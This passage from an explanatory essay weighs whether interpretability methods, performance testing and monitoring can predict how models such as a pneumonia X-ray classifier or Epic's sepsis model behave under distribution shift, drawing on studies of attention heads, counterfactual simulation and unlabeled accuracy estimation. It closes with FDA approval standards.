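| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training and validation |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Training and validation |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | New test only |

These networks are in the same situation as models D and M, but they learned their rules through ordinary training. The 270 networks had one, two or three layers, and varied in width, random seed, order of training data and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). All reached at least 99% accuracy on validation data. On the new strings, 66 networks labeled everything true, as the counting rule requires, while 28 agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many others fell in between. Sometimes changing only the random seed or the order of the data shifted agreement with the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

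Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads, the components that control how much information it takes from each earlier position in the input. They measured how much attention each head gave to every bracket when the network reached the end of a string, just before answering. A network has to detect "violations", positions where more brackets have closed than opened, to follow the nesting rule but not the counting rule. The researchers therefore looked for heads that separated violations from all other positions. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

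Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule, 32% had no hierarchical head, probably because they implemented the rule in another way. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on networks that had not been used to develop the predictor. They compared it with one predictor that used 15 simple attention statistics and another that used only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay). The table gives the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting network.

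| Predictor | Other networks with similar settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a network's training settings were familiar, they were more useful than its attention patterns for predicting its behavior on unseen inputs. Attention patterns still helped for networks with new settings, but the settings themselves were almost useless.

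A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move "does", the main verb's auxiliary, to the front, but one that had learned to move the first auxiliary would move "doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences. Of the networks with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the correct rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks did, so knowing that a network had such a head improved the prediction only modestly.

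### Patterns that predict a rule but suppress it

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads that predict the nesting rule also carry it out, using an ablation that forced every head to spread its attention evenly. The results depended on the type of hierarchical head. "Violation-detecting" heads always attend more to violations. "Sign-matching" heads do so only if the string as a whole has too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

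When a network had violation-detecting heads on the new strings, ablating them made it follow the nesting rule less, as expected. But ablating sign-matching heads made networks that had them on those strings follow the rule more. Having sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. Ablating one head at a time gave similar but weaker results. In the experiment with English questions, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect.

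The reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classified them on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce agreement with the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the new ones. An analyst with only familiar strings could therefore have described a head's behavior on them correctly and still been wrong about its role on new strings.

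The effects of ablation on familiar data also poorly predicted its effects on new data. Ablation reduced validation accuracy by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on the new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for a loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, a developer who disabled part of the pneumonia classifier and saw no change on images from Hospitals A and B could not conclude that the part would be unimportant at Hospital C. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating part of a language model supports a claim about the effect over the prompts in the experiment. Researchers need further assumptions or data to extend that claim.

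Eighteen one-layer networks trained without weight decay unexpectedly ignored both rules on the new strings and answered true if the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones and would have limited their accuracy to 75%. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. With weight decay, every one-layer network followed the counting rule.

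These 18 networks resemble model G, whose rule for the new scanner had no effect on any validation image. Nobody designed them to behave that way, so ordinary training can produce a hidden switch, at least in very small networks. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly indicated that the networks wouldn't follow the nesting rule, but not which rule they would follow instead.

### Why the forecast needed other models

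A hierarchical head is evidence about how a network will behave because Li and colleagues tested many other networks on the new strings and saw what those with such heads did. The idea that networks with a head that tracks violations might follow the nesting rule came from thinking about the task, but the 96% figure came from the 180 networks.

That reliability may not hold for networks from a different population. Suppose that half of the networks in a population follow the nesting rule and that a hierarchical head is as reliable a sign of this as just described. The head would then appear in 68% of the networks that follow the rule and about 3% of the others. At the same rates, in a population where 5% of networks follow the rule, only 56% of those with such a head would follow it. To interpret a hierarchical head in a single network, an analyst has to know how often comparable networks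 follow the rule.

For the pneumonia classifier, developers could train many versions on images from Hospitals A and B, test them all on images like those from Hospital C, and look for an internal pattern that separates the versions that do well from those that do badly. They would need a lot of versions, because even if 20 had the pattern and all 20 did well, the developers could only say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of versions with the pattern would fail. Anyone with suitable images for this study could also test the actual classifier on them directly.

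The population could be more useful if the developers retrained the classifier every year in much the same way, because they could then check each new version for the pattern before collecting new test data. But even modest changes to the training could weaken the forecast, since the AUC dropped from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that conditions were unusually favorable. The tasks were artificial, the possible rules were known, and the bracket networks had at most 153,000 parameters. In a large model, a single attention head usually matters less, and researchers may not know which rules to look for.

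### Checking answers one at a time

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger network, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tests whether someone who knows how the model solves a task can tell which of its answers are correct when the prompts change.

The researchers started from descriptions of each task that earlier work had proposed and verified. One task is to decide whether a price lies within a range. A simple description has two intermediate variables, "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", and the answer is yes if both are true. They then searched for the part of the network's internal activity that carries each variable.

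The search works by transplanting activity between prompts. Suppose that the model correctly answers yes when asked whether $5 is between $3 and $8. A second prompt asks the same about $2, which is below the lower limit. Let $r_{\text{base}}$ be the internal activity at a chosen place for the first prompt and $r_{\text{source}}$ the activity there for the second. The researchers replace the first with

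$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}.$$

Here $Q$ picks out a few directions in the activity. The formula replaces the first prompt's activity along those directions with the second prompt's and leaves the rest unchanged. If the directions encode "above the lower limit", the answer to the first prompt should switch to no. Training adjusts $Q$ so that these replacements have the expected effect as often as possible across thousands of prompt pairs.

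Huang and colleagues then used these variables to judge new answers in two ways:

- Counterfactual simulation transplants the variable from a new prompt into several old prompts that the model answered correctly. If the old answers change as the task description predicts, the model probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is probably correct.
- Value probing trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activity. If the classifier is unsure about a new prompt, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

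The other tasks were to complete a sentence with the correct name, give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter. The researchers tested two kinds of prompt change on each of the five tasks. The table covers one change per task and shows the AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For both the confidence measure and counterfactual simulation, it uses the version that scored best.

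| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Missing name, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | >0.99 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

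Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker. Simulation's advantage grew with the size of the shift. When the prompt for the city task contained examples only from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. When the examples came only from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

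This is good evidence that internal mechanisms can indicate errors under distribution shift, but the method doesn't provide a forecast before deployment, because it judges one answer at a time, once the new prompt is available. At Hospital C, a doctor could in principle use it to identify a doubtful classifier output for a particular X-ray, but a reviewer could not have used it to predict how many such X-rays there would be. If C supplied unlabeled images in advance, the developers could count the outputs flagged as doubtful, but they couldn't determine from an AUC how many of those were actual errors.

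The researchers also chose changes that left the correct way to solve each task the same. For example, the currency symbol doesn't affect whether a price is within a range. If C's patients had scars from old tuberculosis, counterfactual simulation would probably give no warning, because the network would process the opacities as usual.

The method also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On exam questions, the researchers understood little beyond how the model selects an option, and with ordinary prompts the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Nobody has a complete description of how a network computes a pneumonia score from pixels. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge can still help, and their results on shifted exam questions support this.

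Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network would follow, and a side effect of learning a rule can indicate this even if it doesn't affect the network's output. Huang and colleagues predicted errors on particular inputs, where it matters whether the usual mechanism worked on that input. Their conclusion that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behavior therefore need not conflict with Li's finding about sign-matching heads.

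### Tests on larger models

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals could become part of its evaluation if they were falsifiable, reproducible across runs, and able to predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. None of the four families of methods the paper rates meets all three standards, and attention patterns fail every one, including prediction.

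The paper contains no new experiment, and its rating of attention seems too harsh given Li's results, though an attention pattern from a single network, with no others to compare it with, would deserve a low rating. Lee and colleagues also give examples of findings that did not carry over to new data. In one, researchers studying chat conversations used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into a large set of features, to find a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

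*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), about Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, offers some more encouraging evidence. It describes the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", for checking whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in deployment. Features learned only from text also responded to the corresponding images, but the researchers caution against inferring much from this. A feature that still responds to its subject in a new setting is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't determine what the model will do there.

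*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that directly tests whether teams can predict the behavior of strong models. Each team receives an olympiad mathematics problem that a model solved correctly and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions, such as one with different side lengths for a triangle. Teams can use the model's weights and internal activity. Unlike the method of Huang and colleagues, the competition requires predictions about inputs that the model hasn't processed yet.

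The organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe of its internal activity was correct 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was correct 69% of the time (±10 points). The organizers scheduled the final results for December 2026. Even a strong winner would have had labeled examples to learn from, because the organizers provide problems on which they have already tested how models respond to such changes.

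### What an approval file would have to supply

To rely on any of the positive results from Singhal, Li or Huang, a developer seeking approval would need to give the regulator more than explanations of validation images.

| Result | What made the prediction possible | Equivalent for the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Examples from the new setting and knowledge of how it differs | X-rays from Hospital C and a correct suspicion about the marker |
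| Li and colleagues | Many similar networks with known behavior after the shift | Many classifiers trained on images from A and B and tested on images like C's |
| Huang and colleagues | A verified description of the task, access to internal activity and the new input | An account of how the network gets from an opacity to its score, and each new X-ray as it arrives |

The first two rows require data from Hospital C or somewhere like it. With enough labeled images from there, the file could report the classifier's error rate directly. Explanations might then help to choose between versions with similar results or to screen a retrained version, if the developers had shown that the same pattern predicted performance in earlier versions. The last row supports warnings during use and doesn't require labeled images from C, but the file would still need evidence of how many errors those warnings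 catch.

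## What performance testing and monitoring support instead

A developer can count a classifier's errors on labeled patients without knowing how it works. Testing could show, for example, that the invented pneumonia classifier misses one sick patient in ten, even if no one knows whether it uses the lungs or the metal letter. But that error rate only supports a forecast for patients like the ones tested, so the developer has to know where those patients came from and which patients the classifier will be used on next.

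### The sampling guarantee

Suppose the developers run the finished classifier on 200 randomly chosen pneumonia patients from Hospitals A and B, and it detects 180. The measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) is $\hat p = 0.9$. Another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure, so the true sensitivity $p$ may be higher or lower. A standard 95% interval contains every $p$ that satisfies

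$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 200$, these values run from about 85% to 93%. The calculation assumes that the 200 patients are independent random draws from the population the classifier will serve. It requires no assumptions about the classifier, so the interval is as valid for a network with millions of parameters as for a two-line rule. It holds even for model G, whose hidden rule does no harm until a new scanner arrives.

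The guarantee covers the average detection rate across all pneumonia patients in the invented pool. About 94% of them come from Hospital A, so the 200 might include 188 from A and 12 from B. If the classifier detected 174 of the patients from A and only 6 of those from B, the overall rate would still be 90%, but the rate for Hospital B would be 50%, with an interval from about 25% to 75%.

Developers can also invalidate the guarantee by using the same test to choose between versions. If 20 versions each had a true sensitivity of 87% and made independent errors, the best would by chance score about 91% on 200 patients.

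### A known change in the mix and an unknown scanner

A test can support a forecast for a different population if the developers know what differs. Suppose that 143 of the 200 patients had severe pneumonia, of whom the classifier detected 140 (98%), and that 57 had mild pneumonia, of whom it detected 40 (70%). If half of Hospital C's pneumonia patients have mild cases, the expected sensitivity there is

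$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.84.$$

The interval also gets wider because the 57 mild patients now count for half of the result. It now runs from about 78% to 90%. The forecast also depends on how many of C's cases are mild and on whether they are as easy to detect as mild cases at A or B, and the test measured neither.

Reweighting does not work for a new scanner because the developers have no detection rate for it. Suppose that C uses the new scanner for 40% of its pneumonia patients and that the 84% figure holds for the rest. Overall sensitivity could then be anywhere from 50%, if the classifier misses everyone on the new scanner, to 90%, if it misses no one. If C used only the new scanner, the range would be 0% to 100%. Knowledge of scanners may give an engineer good reasons to expect the new images to resemble the old ones, but testing 2,000 more patients at A and B would not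 narrow the range much.

### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

The neural networks that Zech and colleagues trained show how misleading a test can be when its X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training data. The researchers had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of Indiana hospitals. The table gives each neural network's AUC.

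| Training data | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The combined network had the best internal score and also the largest drop. When the researchers set its cutoff to catch 95% of pneumonias in each test set, it wrongly flagged 29% of the other patients in the internal test and 77% in Indiana.

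Most of the 0.931 AUC had little to do with detecting pneumonia in the images. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, and in roughly three quarters of those pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by telling the two hospitals apart. The combined network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients.

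The researchers then varied this cue. They assembled five training pools, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate, but divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals differently in each pool.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same pool | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
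| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The order in the last column is the exact reverse of the order in the column before it. A developer who chose the network with the best internal score would have chosen the worst one for Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so each Indiana score is uncertain by about nine points either way, and the exact ranking could be partly luck. The gap between the internal and Indiana scores is clearer and was significant for all four unbalanced pools.

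External validation, testing a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it, exposed this failure. But it would not reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital. For example, Zech and colleagues say a network for detecting collapsed lungs might learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat them, and so miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital system. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable scanners came from a different manufacturer than those on the wards, and the hospital's archive stored their images with black and white reversed. A network could distinguish the two departments without error, but the researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues,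 2024) also reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, sells a model that warns doctors about patients at risk. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

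*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* that Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

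Epic disputed the study, and the two results differed partly because each side measured something different. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes also don't establish when sepsis began, and a warning is of little use once a doctor is treating the patient for it. A test result can therefore be accurate without showing whether a tool's warnings would help doctors.

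The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, which is fairly readable, though Epic kept it proprietary. Reading it might have prompted the right question about one input, whether the patient had received antibiotics. A doctor could have objected that antibiotics usually mean someone already suspects an infection. But no one could have learned from the coefficients that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. That figure also didn't hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

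Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version did better than the first at all four.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
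|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that detects 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from three sites of its own, so the company's test was a reasonable guide to how well the new version ranks patients. It was less helpful for choosing which score should trigger an alert. The score runs from 0 to 100, and Emory's cutoff of 37 would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Each of the four systems had first adjusted the model to its own patients, so the results may not hold for a hospital that installs it unadjusted.

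The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all cases there. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

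### Estimating accuracy without labels

Local validation needs labels, which a radiologist would have to supply at Hospital C. Unlabeled X-rays are much easier to get, so developers would like to estimate accuracy from those alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible without assumptions about the shift. Even if developers knew the full distribution of images and labels at A and B, and of images at C, they could determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at C only if this knowledge and their assumptions allowed just one possible $P(Y \mid X)$ there.

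One of their examples carries over to X-rays. Suppose that the classifier raises an alarm for every lung opacity, that 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients have one, and that 30% of patients in the validation data have pneumonia. Opacities then appear in 34% of those X-rays. At Hospital C, they appear in only 12%. The developers can see this without labels, but two explanations fit:

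| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The chance that a given image shows pneumonia | How pneumonia looks on an X-ray |
| Patients with pneumonia at C | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| Correct alarms at C | 79% | 19% |
| Overall accuracy at C | 93.5% | 90% |

The labeled images from A and B and the unlabeled ones from C are identical in both columns. A formula that gives the correct answer under one kind of shift must therefore give a wrong answer under the other. If the developers know which kind they have, they can reweight the validation results. For covariate shift, the error rate at C is

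$$\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\left[\frac{p_C(x)}{p_{A,B}(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y]\right],$$

where $p$ is how common an image is and the last term is 1 when the classifier is wrong. This requires every kind of image at C to occur at A or B as well. For the new scanner the denominator is zero, which is the formal version of having nothing to reweight.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. The developers set a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. If the classifier gets 10% of them wrong and is less than 80% confident on 10% of them, the threshold is 80%. If 18% of the images from C then fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate at C is 18%.

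On a range of benchmarks, including corrupted photographs and unseen subgroups, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. So such estimates can be useful in practice despite the impossibility proof. But the method must fail for some shifts, and it does so without warning. For example, if C's opacities were mostly old tuberculosis scars and the network was confident about them, the estimated error would stay low.

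Validation accuracy may not show even which version will be best at C. If one version beats another on every kind of case and only the mix changes, it will stay ahead. Otherwise the order can reverse. For example, a version with 98% sensitivity on severe cases and 70% on mild ones narrowly beats a version with 91% and 85% in the original mix (90% against 89%), but loses in an even mix (84% against 88%). In the experiment with five training pools, the highest-scoring networks led because they recognized the hospital, which did not help in Indiana. When pneumonia rates were equal, recognizing the hospital gave no advantage, and the internal and external scores nearly matched.

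Some other methods test a model in several labeled settings and fit a line relating its accuracy to a measure of how far the data have shifted. They then use the line to predict accuracy in a new setting. Garg and colleagues found that this relation can change with the kind of shift. A line that fits well across blurred photographs, for example, may not predict accuracy on new types of patients.

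### Validation or explanation

Several authors conclude that medicine should rely on validation instead of explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that demonstrated accuracy should matter more than explainability. Babic and colleagues also compare medical AI to drugs, which many physicians prescribe without knowing how the trials went because they trust the approval process. They warn that post hoc explanations create "ersatz understanding", in which people feel they understand a black box but don't.

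In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that choosing between validation and explanation is a false dichotomy, since a developer can validate a model thoroughly and explain it too. They point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enroll unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. They think explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial and help doctors notice failures that the trial missed.

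They agree, however, that explanations cannot replace validation. They have also softened their claims since a 2022 preprint of the article, which called explainability "our main tool against loss of control". The published version calls it "a useful tool". The preprint also said that explanations had led developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, while the published version says only that this may happen.

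Much of the remaining disagreement is about aims other than prediction. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model decides who gets one. A patient who is turned down may want to contest the decision, but can't learn what to contest from knowing that the model is 90% accurate. Babic and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't enough here. They recommend using a readable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because a post hoc explanation might not give the actual reason. The patient is asking about a decision already made, so a faithful answer would be valuable even if it didn't help anyone predict decisions about future patients.

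The objection that Cinà and colleagues attribute to Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) is also mostly about single cases. The objection is that doctors often can't judge whether an explanation for one patient makes sense and fall back on intuition, although explanations may help people study a model's general behavior. This doesn't rule out having a reviewer examine many explanations before approval. Cinà and colleagues respond that the problem is worst for images and smaller for records with named values, such as glucose.

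It remains unclear whether explanations improve predictions when testing is limited. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) suggests that explanations can be useful when developers can't test a system adequately before release, but can't guarantee that the system has the desired properties. With a rare disease, for instance, a model that makes no errors on 30 patients could still have an error rate of nearly 10%, so a doctor's objection to one of its rules would be useful. But with so few patients, it's also hard to check whether such objections are usually right.

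Cinà and colleagues give no figures for how often explanations lead developers to discard a bad model rather than a good one. At the invented rates used earlier for reviewers who read heat maps, two of every three models they flagged had no shortcut. Developers who discarded every flagged model before a trial would lose many good ones, so it would be better to run a cheap follow-up test on the flagged models.

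### Explanations as alarms after release

Explanations can also help developers monitor a model once hospitals are using it. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, designed a detector that needs no new labels. It works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP scores for the validation cases and for a batch of new cases, using the same model for both.
2. Train a second, simple classifier to guess from a case's scores which of the two groups it belongs to.
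3. Measure this classifier's AUC on cases it has not seen. A result near 0.5 means that it can't tell the groups apart, while a clearly higher one means that the model is using its inputs differently.
4. Look at which scores the second classifier relies on, to find the features behind the change.

Unlike a monitor of the raw data, the detector can ignore changes that don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose technicians at A and B start putting the metal letter on every image, while the patients stay the same. A monitor of the raw data would raise an alarm for both model D, which uses only the disease sign, and model M, which uses only the marker. With interventional SHAP scores, the marker's score for model D is always zero, so only model M would trigger the detector. However, the paper defines its scores with the conditional formula, which can give an unused feature some of the credit,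 so model D could trigger the detector too.

The detector can also pick up changes that leave the outputs looking normal. Because SHAP scores are complete, any change in the distribution of outputs also changes the distribution of scores, but the scores can shift even when the distribution of outputs stays the same. Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the ranges are swapped, the sums look the same as before, but the distribution of scores changes. The model is just as accurate after the swap, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that performance has dropped.

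Mougan and colleagues tested the detector by gradually increasing a shift and checking how closely each monitor's reading followed it. In one test, two inputs that had been independent became increasingly correlated. In the others, they trained income-prediction models on data from white people and then added a growing share of people from another group. The table gives the correlation between the reading and the size of the shift, where 1 is ideal.

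| What the monitor compares | Correlated inputs | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Model outputs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of the most important features | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Only SHAP scores worked almost perfectly in all three tests, but comparing outputs came close. Counting outputs can also be enough in practice. When the breast-screening system's recall rate tripled after a software update, for example, nobody needed explanations to see that something had changed. The detector is more clearly useful for finding the cause. For an income model trained on Californian data from 2014, it detected little change in California in 2018 and the most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the difference.

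These correlations measure whether the alarm grows with the shift, not whether it grows with the model's errors. The researchers tested the approach only on tables of data with named features, and they leave open whether it would work for images such as X-rays.

The detector can't catch a shift that changes the diagnoses but not the distribution of images, and better SHAP scores wouldn't help. Suppose another lung disease spreads around Hospital A. Opacities remain as common as before and look the same, but half of those that would once have been pneumonia are now the other disease. The images have the same distribution and the network hasn't changed, so its outputs and SHAP scores, which are calculated without the label $Y$, have the same distributions too. The detector's AUC stays at 0.5 while the share of the network's alarms that are correct falls by half. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge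 this limit and add that their method can't predict how much performance will drop under a shift. The proof by Garg and colleagues implies that no other method based only on unlabeled data could do so in general.

Explanations can help again once new labels are available. Developers can train a second model on the newly labeled cases and compare its SHAP scores with those of the original. In one synthetic example, the target changed from $X_1^2X_2$ to $X_1X_2^2$. The inputs, targets and outputs kept the same distributions, but the SHAP scores differed. Developers could also use the new labels to measure the original model's error rate directly, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding which relation changed.

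Collecting the labels takes time. If sensitivity at Hospital C fell from 90% to 80%, a sample of 100 pneumonia patients would typically give an interval of about 71% to 87%, enough to show the drop. But at a pneumonia rate of 5%, finding them means labeling about 2,000 randomly chosen X-rays. The hospital could use an alarm from the detector to decide when to label a sample early. The hospital would still have to label some X-rays on a regular schedule, because a change in what opacities indicate would not trigger an alarm.

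A deployed model can also influence the labels that people later use to judge it. The 2026 study of Epic's model counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. The model's warning might prompt those orders, which would make the warning look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version went into use, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely. Hospital C could reduce the same risk by having radiologists label its monitoring sample without seeing the classifier's output.

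## How the FDA weighs transparency against test results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether a company may sell a device like the pneumonia classifier before most hospitals have any results of their own. When it allows a sale, it is in effect predicting how the device will perform, and it bases that prediction mainly on tests. The agency also asks for transparency, by which it mostly means clear information for users about the device and its performance, not an account of how the model reached a particular output. The main exception is some decision support software, which companies can sell without FDA review if doctors can check the basis for its advice.

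### The two legal standards

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. To sell a device in the highest class, a company must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA regulations define both words by results. A device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. The same standard determines which devices belong in the middle class. The FDA (2026) explained when classifying one new device that the middle class is for devices whose safety and effectiveness the general rules alone can't reasonably assure, but which the agency knows enough about to write special rules, which can include required performance tests.

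Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, an easier route in which the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, and the American Hospital Association says more than 96% were cleared through 510(k), as 24x7 reported in *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

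The older device doesn't have to contain any AI. A neural network can be equivalent to software that follows written rules if, among other conditions, the two have the same intended use and the network raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. So a company that replaces a readable product with an opaque one can still use the readable one as its point of comparison.

Neither standard requires anyone to be able to explain the model's outputs. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA background paper for an advisory meeting, describes AI models that don't generate content as generally reproducible, "even if not fully explainable or transparent". A reproducible model gives the same X-ray the same score every time, which makes test results repeatable, but it can still fail on new kinds of input. Model G, the invented classifier,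 is perfectly reproducible and still ignores disease on images from a new scanner.

### What the 2025 draft guidance asks for

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is the most detailed account of what the FDA wants to see in an application. The agency issued it in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only contain recommendations. According to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, the American Medical Association welcomed the draft's advice on labeling and communicating test results, and urged the agency to finalize it.

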